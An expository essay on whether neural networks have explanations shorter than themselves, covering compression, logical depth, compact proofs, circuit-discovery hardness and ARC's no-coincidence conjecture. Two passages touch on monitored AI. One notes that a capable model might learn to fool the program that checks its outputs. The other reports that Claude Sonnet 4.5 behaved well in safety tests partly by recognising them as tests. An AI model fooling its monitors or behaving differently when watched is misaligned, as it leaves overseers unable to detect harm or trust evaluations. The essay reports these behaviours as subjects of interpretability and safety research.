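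The clock method isn't clearly shorter than a bag of rules when both are measured in bits. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each important neuron's input with a formula that has 27 adjustable numbers. At 8 bits each, that is 216 bits per neuron, or about 991,000 bits for the 4,587 neurons they studied in GPT-J. The general method is short, but a description of how these neurons implement it is longer than a list of labels. The longer description is better tested, though. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with the formulas' values, the network kept about 75 percent of its accuracy.

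The number of rules also depends on the range of problems. If we extend the answers from three digits to four, range rules of the same width need ten times as many labels, while digit rules need only one more set. A general method for adding digits and carrying stays the same length.

### A complete list or fragments of a pattern?

The list of rules may be the final explanation. Training favors any change that lowers the loss, including a rule that slightly improves some answers without being part of a larger method. In Pythia, the final rules appeared gradually over training, as we would expect if the network had learned them one at a time. The model's errors also fit this explanation, since a correct general method would not fail on 3 percent of simple additions. But a network could also build a general method gradually and carry it out imprecisely, so neither observation is conclusive.

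The modular addition networks described earlier suggest instead that apparently separate rules can be parts of one pattern. Their neurons could have looked like hundreds of separate rules until researchers found the integral that the neurons jointly approximate. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, so their categories may divide up a single pattern in the network's computation.

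Researchers could test the two readings for Llama 3 by fitting a common formula to half of the arithmetic neurons and using it to predict how the other half behave. They would then replace the real neurons with the predicted ones and compare the network's accuracy with that of a version in which each neuron follows its own rule. The rules would be fragments of a pattern if the formula matched or beat their accuracy with fewer bits in total, especially if it also predicted which sums the model gets wrong. If every neuron still needed its own unrelated settings, that would favour reading the rules as a list, though a better formula might still exist.

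## Is the shortest explanation one that people can follow?

If somebody found a common formula for the arithmetic neurons in Llama 3, it might take fewer bits than the list of rules and still be harder to follow. A reader can understand each rule by itself, but would have to work out what the formula implies for each neuron.

### A program and its comments

A programmer can test whether a positive whole number n is a power of two by calculating

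n&(n−1)

and checking whether the result is zero. The & sign compares two numbers in binary and keeps a 1 only where both have one. Few people can see from the expression why this works, but a comment can explain it. Subtracting 1 turns the last 1 in n into a 0 and any 0s after it into 1s, so the & removes the last 1 and leaves the rest of n unchanged. For 12, 1100 & 1011 gives 1000. For 8, 1000 & 0111 gives 0000, because 8 has only a single 1, as every power of two does.

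The expression has 7 characters and the comment well over 100. Deleting the comment doesn't change what the program does, so a shortest program never contains comments. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, points out that a shortest program is also incompressible, apart from a constant number of bits, because otherwise a still shorter program could unpack and run it. A shortest program therefore lacks the repeated patterns and descriptive names that help people read code, and it can look like a record of coin tosses.

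A long explanation can be easy to use if readers need only a small part of it at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this property local decodability. In the decomposed 67-million-parameter model, an average token needs 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents. If each had a reliable 40-bit label, a reader could follow one token by reading 8,200 bits of labels instead of all 399,000. Independent additivity is a condition of this kind. Compressing an explanation further tends to make its parts harder to retrieve separately, though according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi the exact limit is unknown.

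### Short descriptions that take too long to use

Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. These rules determine everything that happens, but anyone who has only the rules must simulate every step. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that an observer with limited computing power does better to learn the objects that emerge and how they behave. One of these, the glider, is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can tell at once that a glider alone on the grid will be a million cells further along each axis after four million steps. This fact about gliders follows from the rules, so including it makes the description longer without adding anything a simulation couldn't find.

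A more extreme case is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually halts. A table showing which programs of up to 40 bits halt may need about a trillion entries, but the first 40 bits of Ω contain the same information. To extract it, we would run all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that had halted reached the value given by those 40 bits. Any program of up to 40 bits still running at that point would never halt. As the number of bits grows, the time this takes grows faster than any computable function, so the short version of the table is useless in practice.

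### Logical depth

Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of how much computation it takes to produce an object from its short descriptions. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. The running time of the shortest program would be a less stable measure, since a program one bit longer might be much faster.

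Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, gives a version in terms of probability. Let P(x) be the probability that a computer with a random program produces x, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

When b = 20, a random program that produces x has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing within t steps.

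A string of zeros is shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because the shortest program just contains the string and prints it. The second million digits of π may be deep, because all the known short programs that calculate them are slow, but nobody has proved that a short, fast one doesn't exist.

The weights of the largest-number network are probably deep too. The training recipe is short, since one line of code can generate the examples, but producing the weights from it takes a whole training run. Suppose the recipe is 20,000 bits long and every program that produces the weights without the training is at least 200,000 bits long. The depth of the weights would then be about the length of the training run, at a significance level of roughly 180,000 bits. Depth measures how much work the short description leaves to its user, but not whether a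 better explanation exists.

We can compare explanations by combining their length and running time. Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. It hardly penalises slow programs, since running a thousand times longer adds only about 10 bits. A fixed limit on running time is stricter. If the limit is shorter than the training run, the training recipe no longer counts as a description, however short it is.

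### Structure for an observer with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* adds such a limit to the two-part code. Among all programs P that can calculate the probability of a dataset X within T steps, and can also generate samples within that time, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of P in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity S_T(X), which measures the structure that an observer limited to T steps can find. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which measures what looks random to that observer.

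A pseudorandom generator shows how much the limit matters. It stretches a short random seed, say 256 bits, into a million bits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. The generator and the seed together are a very short description of the output. But someone with only the output and a realistic amount of time can't find that description. For this observer, the output has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no structure.

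AlphaZero learned to play board games better than people by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so the trained network has a low Kolmogorov complexity. An observer who can't repeat the training has to learn the strategies some other way, and a program that contains them may be long. On this view, computation can create structure that the observer has to learn, even though the process that produced it has a short description.

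Epiplexity describes data, but we can treat a network's answers as data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines a conditional version for predicting outputs from given inputs. For the largest-number network, the 200-bit program and the code for the network's errors take about 240,200 bits, compared with 266,240 for the weights at full precision. The program gives the shorter description, so by this comparison the network has 200 bits of structure and its errors are noise. But if 8 bits per weight were enough to reproduce every answer, including the wrong ones, the rounded weights would be shorter still, at 66,560 bits. All of those bits would count as structure, although people find the 200-bit program far easier to understand.

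### Proofs that nobody can read through

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this, the four-colour theorem, in 1976 with the help of a computer. They drew up a list of more than a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that any smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one of them. The computer then checked that no such map could contain any arrangement on the list, so no map needs five colours.

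The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this changed what mathematicians accept as a proof. Until then, he thought, proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read all of a proof and see that it was correct. Nobody could do that here, so belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly. One reply is that mathematicians also rely on fallible checking when they accept very long proofs written by hand. Others later shortened the list to 633 arrangements and checked the whole proof with proof-checking software. This made the result more certain but did not help readers much in understanding why four colours are always enough.

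Compact proofs about networks similarly divide the work between people and machines. The cubic proof for the largest-number network takes about 33 million operations, so a person checking one per second would need more than a year. People can read the mathematical argument that the computation never overstates a network's accuracy, and leave the computation to a machine.

### Explanations for algorithms

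ARC expects the structure of most neural networks to be too complex for people to understand in full. An explanation would be in a formal language and could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm, rather than a person, would read it and calculate, for example, how often the network does something catastrophic.

ARC gives the example of a second program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which is true of one output in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing all three conditions together would take about 10¹⁸.

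The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If all three always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. A person could examine one claim of independence but not a million, so they would have to trust the estimator. An estimator requires more trust than a proof checker because a heuristic estimate can be wrong even if every calculation is correct.

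An ARC researcher has suggested that such an explanation might be a series of programs. For AlphaZero, the first would be the short training program and its random seed, and each later program would be longer but faster than the one before. Each step would resemble the step from the rules of the Game of Life to the behaviour of gliders. The researcher describes these ideas as half-baked, and ARC has no worked example of such a series.

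### A list of explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the idea that a good explanation should help people understand something. They require an explanation of a network to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a chain of causes step by step, and make predictions that tests could refute. They choose between explanations that meet these conditions using virtues drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

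| Virtue | An explanation has it if |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | it gives the observed data a high probability |
| Precision | it rules out many possible observations |
| Prior | it is plausible given what we already know |
| Descriptiveness and power | it predicts single observations well |
| Co-explanation and unification | it connects separate observations |
| Consistency | it contains no contradiction |
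| Simplicity | it has few entities, a short description or a short generating program |
| Fruitfulness | it predicts data that were unavailable when someone devised it |
| Falsifiability | a test could refute it |
| Hard-to-varyness | no small change to it would be an improvement |
| Nomologicity | it appeals to general laws |

They give formulas for most of these virtues. Co-explanation, for example, is the logarithm of the ratio of the joint probability that an explanation gives to all the data to the product of the probabilities it gives to each item separately. Suppose an explanation implies that a network treats ten inputs the same way, but leaves open which of two equally likely ways. Each output has a probability of 1/2, so the product is 1/1,024. The joint probability is 1/2, because the first output determines the other nine. The ratio is 512, so the co-explanation is 9 bits.

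An explanation E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k measures the complexity of E. If k is a length in bits, this is the length of the two-part code with a minus sign. The condition then means that no small edit would shorten the total message. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an example from the physicist David Deutsch. The Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter is easy to follow, but we could replace the characters without changing its predictions. It is also false, since it implies that winter comes to the whole Earth at once. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains why the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and none of its details can easily be changed.

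Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four kinds of method by these standards:

- Sorting inputs or activations into clusters gives testable explanations of adjustable simplicity, but no chain of causes.
- SAEs also give testable explanations, and use one dictionary for many activations. But some active features hardly affect the network's output, so researchers can change them freely and the explanation is not hard to vary.
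- Circuits give accurate causal explanations that researchers can test by intervening on the network. But researchers usually study each circuit separately and rarely find laws that cover several.
- Compact proofs directly reward accuracy and simplicity, and generally require a causal explanation. They evaluate explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

A complete record of the network's computation on an input is accurate, precise, causal and falsifiable, but it is not simple, fruitful or hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider these last three virtues the most important.

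None of the virtues in the table requires an explanation that people can follow. The rubric gives full marks for simplicity to methods that measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, which would favour the shortest program even if no one could read it. Local decodability comes closest to a requirement about readers, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention it only in an appendix as a possible addition.

### Predictions from short explanations

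A more direct test of a readable explanation is whether it helps somebody predict what the network will do. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI ran this test with a language model as the reader. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on texts that activated the neuron. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers scored how well the predictions matched the real values. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

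Even those scores may be too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident about and found high error rates, with little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied. Newer models may write better descriptions, and single neurons may be the wrong units to describe.

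The results with people are also mixed. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal asked people to predict the outputs of text and tabular-data classifiers with and without explanations from five methods. The explanations clearly improved predictions for only a few combinations of method and task, and people's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones would help them. Most of the explanations were of single outputs, such as which words mattered, so the study doesn't show how useful a good account of a network's mechanism would be.

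An explanation can also seem right because its readers have seen too little data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on the language model BERT, in which a neuron could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. Someone who looked at only one of the collections would have found an explanation that was short and clear but false.

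An estimate based on an unreadable explanation could avoid this mistake if the estimator took account of everything the neuron does. But it covers only the outcome that somebody chose to estimate. In ARC's example, that outcome is the second program flagging an output, and ARC acknowledges that a capable model might learn to fool that program. The estimated probability of a flag could then be correct and very low while the model did harm that the program missed. A person who could read even part of the explanation might notice that the model was representing the program that checks it.

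## Could a trained network have no explanation shorter than itself?

Some researchers doubt that large trained networks have any short explanation, even one that nobody can read. They think such networks may be explanatorily irreducible, meaning that no adequate explanation is substantially shorter than the network itself.

### Irreducible in what sense?

The answer depends on the target of the explanation, the error we tolerate and the time we allow the explanation to run. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, the 200-bit sentence is enough if the target is the network's answers and we tolerate disagreement on 0.1 percent of inputs. If we tolerate no disagreement, we have to add about 240,000 bits to correct the errors, and the description becomes 90 percent as long as the stored weights. If the target is the exact weights, the only much shorter description we have is the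 training recipe, and a time limit shorter than the training run rules that out.

We also have to decide how long the network itself is. At 32 bits per weight, almost any network looks reducible, because rounding the weights to 8 bits cuts its length to a quarter without explaining anything. It is fairer to compare an explanation with the shortest plain list of rounded weights that stays within the same error. For the largest-number network, that list might take only 66,560 bits, far fewer than the sentence with its list of errors.

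### Most strings cannot be shortened

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The number of programs with at most n − k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1,

and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can be shortened by k bits or more. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits, however long the strings are. Of all possible lists of 66,560 bits, fewer than one in 2³³²⁷⁹ has a description half as long.

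The same argument works for functions, but with fewer bits, because many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function. If networks of a given size can compute 2ᵐ noticeably different functions, most of those functions take about m bits to describe, and m may be much smaller than the number of bits in the weights. The local learning coefficient is one attempt to measure this redundancy.

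Neither version answers the question for trained networks, because training doesn't pick weights at random. Photographs can be compressed, even though most grids of coloured dots look like static and can't be. Similarly, the weights of the largest-number network can be compressed if there is no time limit on reconstructing them, because the training recipe is a shorter description that reproduces them.

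Knowing that a network performs well guarantees only a limited saving in the length of its description. Suppose one in every 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings of the weights achieves a low loss. We could describe any low-loss network by its position in a list of them all, which saves 1,000 bits out of 66,560. By the counting argument, most networks on that list can't be shortened much further. A trained network can have a much shorter description than this only if training favours simple networks among those that perform equally well.

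### Why nobody can prove it for a particular network

Almost all long strings are incompressible, but it is nearly impossible to prove that a particular string is incompressible. Chaitin showed this in the 1970s with a variant of the argument that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

A program can go through all possible proofs in a formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, stop at the first proof that some string x has a complexity above a million bits, and print x. Suppose this program is 20,000 bits long. If it ever stopped, it would be a 20,000-bit description of a string that supposedly has none below a million bits. So if the system is consistent, it contains no such proof. The same argument works for any threshold above the length of the search program, so this system can't prove that any string has a complexity much above 20,000 bits, however complex the string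 is.

Adding axioms raises the threshold by only about the number of bits needed to state them. So if we repeatedly fail to find a short description of a large network, we may suspect that none exists, but we can't prove it.

The theorem applies to descriptions without a time limit. With a limit, we could in principle run every shorter program for the permitted time and see whether any reproduces the target. To show that a network of 66,560 bits has no description half as long, we would have to run about 2³³²⁸¹ programs.

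If we know where a network's information came from, we can limit how much shorter than the network a description of it could be. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, a network with 6.86 million weights saved about 25 million bits in encoding random strings. A much shorter description of the network's predictions would also give a much shorter description of the strings, which is almost impossible for random strings. Any description of those predictions must therefore take at least about 25 million bits. The weights take about 110 million bits at 16 bits each, so no description could be more than about 4.4 times shorter. We can't do this calculation for ordinary text because we don't know how much of its information is random.

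### Computations without shortcuts

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram argues that trained networks usually have no explanation of the kind people want. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find out what it does much faster than carrying out its steps. The path of a lone glider in the Game of Life is reducible, but Wolfram thinks that even very simple programs often produce irreducible behaviour.

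To see what training does with such programs, he replaced the neural network with a grid in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. The rule sets the cell's colour based on the colours of three cells in the previous row. His training procedure changes the rule in one randomly chosen cell and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. One goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps.

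The procedure reached the goal, but different runs found different solutions, and most were complicated patterns with no visible mechanism. Wolfram could construct a simple solution himself by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the procedure usually didn't find it. He got similar results when he trained grids to compute a numerical function. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the finished pattern is that those stones happened to fit.

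The grids illustrate why a short solution to a task need not explain the solution that training found. But computational irreducibility concerns running time, and an irreducible process can have a very short description. Suppose a grid has 5,000 cells, and training changed the rule in 20 of them. Listing those cells takes about 246 bits, compared with 5,000 bits to record the rule in every cell. Even with that short list, we would still have to run the grid to find out when the pattern dies. Wolfram's argument is therefore a bigger problem for compact proofs and mechanistic estimates, which are supposed to save computation, than for short descriptions.

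His evidence is also mostly visual. He infers that there is no mechanism because none is apparent in his pictures, but the neurons in the modular addition networks looked just as disorderly before researchers found the integral they approximate. Wolfram allows for exceptions, which he calls pockets of reducibility. The motion of gas molecules is irreducible in detail, for example, but the gas as a whole follows simple laws. He doubts that the pockets in a neural network will necessarily concern anything we want to know. *The limited upside of interpretability* applies the same idea to an AI system interacting with its environment, and suggests that coarse models of the whole interaction are more promising than predictions from the system's internal details.

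### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a more practical argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes perhaps a kilobyte. If a kilobyte were enough, they argue, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

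Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a summary drops the rare cases that no simple rule gets right. Much of a model's size may be there to handle those cases, which are often where the risks are. In the terms used here, their objection is to a generous error tolerance.

This is a strong argument against explaining a whole language model in one paragraph, but the claim that no explanation is shorter than the model is much stronger. A one-terabyte model is a billion times as long as a one-kilobyte paragraph, so an explanation could be much shorter than the model and still far too long to read. An explanation of 10 gigabytes, for example, would be a hundred times shorter. The inference from a short explanation to a small model also assumes that the explanation runs quickly, which AlphaZero's short training program does not. Hinton's remark shows only that nobody had found simple rules for pedestrians,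 not that none exist.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the record of interpretability research. In one case, researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handle a specific task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts did worse, so the explanation was incomplete. We would expect such failures if large models were irreducible, but also if the methods were poor.

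### Short explanations that nobody can find

Cryptography provides clear cases where a short explanation exists but can't be found in practice. Suppose an engineer writes a circuit of 1,000 gates and disguises it by repeatedly replacing small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing. The result might have 100,000 gates and no visible structure. The engineer has a description about a hundred times shorter, but if the disguise is good enough, nobody else could feasibly recover it. Somebody could build such a circuit into a neural network. Ordinary training isn't designed to disguise anything, so we can't infer from this example how often trained networks have explanations this hard to find.

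Random training data raise the same problem. Computers usually produce "random" strings with a pseudorandom generator, so the strings a network memorises may have a very short description that a researcher can't find from the network alone.

Even checking a short explanation can be hard. A single input on which the original circuit and the disguised one disagree shows that they differ, but to show that they agree on every input, we may have to try them all. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, proves that this problem is as hard as any in the class coNP, even for reversible circuits, which lose no information between input and output. Computer scientists don't expect any fast method to solve every problem in that class.

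Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove similar results about neural networks. They treat a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons. A typical problem is to find a circuit, with at most a given number of neurons, that gives the same output as the whole network on a certain input. They show that many such problems are NP-hard, so unless a widely held conjecture is false, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows as a power of the network's size. Limiting the number of layers doesn't generally remove the difficulty. For many of the problems, an efficient algorithm can't even guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

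A weaker goal is easy to reach. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break it. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and fails when all of them are removed. We can put the neurons in any order and remove the first 500. If the rest still gives the right output, we try removing the first 750, and otherwise the first 250. After about ten tests, each halving the remaining range, we have a working circuit that fails if we remove the next neuron in the order. But it may contain hundreds of neurons that it doesn't need.

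These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to analyse, but trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider worst-case analysis appropriate because we know little about which networks are easy. The results also don't show whether short explanations exist, since every network has a smallest circuit whether or not anyone can find it.

### Do coincidences have reasons?

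ARC's main argument that explanations exist rests on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which says that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. A trained network's low loss would be an outrageous coincidence if its weights were random, so ARC expects the network's structure to explain it.

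ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture that could be true or false. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards. For a circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, let P(C) be the statement that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random rearrangement of all possible strings, each of these inputs would have a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output, so P(C) would be true with a probability of about

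(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, we would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits satisfy P anyway. For example, if C flips every bit, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones.

According to the conjecture, there is an algorithm V that receives C and a string π, runs in a time that grows only as a power of the size of its input, and meets two conditions:

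- Whenever P(C) is true, some π makes V accept, and the length of π is at most a fixed power of the size of C.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The string π serves as the explanation. ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 for every input. This didn't work because many random circuits have that property, and V could test a few inputs and ignore π. With P, testing a few inputs gives V almost no information when n is large.

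V may accept some circuits for which P is false. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. P then depends only on the scrambled bits. Of their possible settings, 2ⁿ end in n zeros, and each has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of still ending in n zeros after the scrambling. We therefore expect one such setting, and the probability that there is none, which would make P true, is about 1/e, or 37 percent. The structure makes P far more likely to be true, but whether it is true still depends on chance, so V has to accept on the basis of the structure alone. In a discussion of the conjecture, Jacob Hilton of ARC makes the related point that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason.

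Nobody has proved the conjecture. If V had to reject every circuit for which P is false, instead of 99 percent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever no input to a circuit has a certain property, there is a short proof of that fact. ARC thinks its weaker version is true but probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out that some circuit satisfies P by luck. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

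There is little evidence from examples. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the reason for P was obvious from looking at the circuit. Larger circuits may have much less obvious structure. In the informal notes *refuting NCP*, awestover instead expects the principle to hold for many roughly compressible systems but not in general. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction.

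Proving the conjecture would not show that networks have explanations shorter than themselves, because π can be much longer than the circuit. ARC suspects that π's length can be nearly proportional to the circuit's size, but that would not make π shorter than the circuit. A network could therefore satisfy ARC's principle and have no explanation shorter than itself. The conjecture also leaves open how to find π.

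### Should researchers keep trying?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, is more cautious in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He grants that it might not be possible to understand networks completely, but thinks recent progress justifies trying.

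Gao's main evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model. Their explanation used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and left out the MLP layers. The weight-sparse models described earlier do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their circuits also still work under a slightly stricter test, in which researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text instead of over examples of the same task.

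This is progress towards networks that people can explain, but Gao and his colleagues trained the sparse models to be simple, so an ordinary model might still have no comparably short explanation. Gao expects that researchers can extend the methods to existing models. He acknowledges that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits, and that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

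One reader objected that AI systems inherit much of the world's detail, so no person could hold a full explanation of one in mind. Gao could reply that a person needs only the details that bear on a particular question. But the reader argued that being certain of the answer would still require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Heuristic arguments would require less, but the reader thinks they are difficult in practice too, partly because networks can compensate when researchers remove a component.

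Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, no longer aims for complete explanations. Robert Wiblin reported in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda writes that the progress of ambitious work, including his team's own, disappointed the team, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that carry out long tasks. The team now starts from a practical problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

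Researchers at Anthropic had a problem of this kind with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They found a direction in its activations related to recognising tests and subtracted it, and the measured rate of bad behaviour rose from zero to about 8 percent. They did this without explaining the rest of the model, so the same method could work on a network that has no short explanation.
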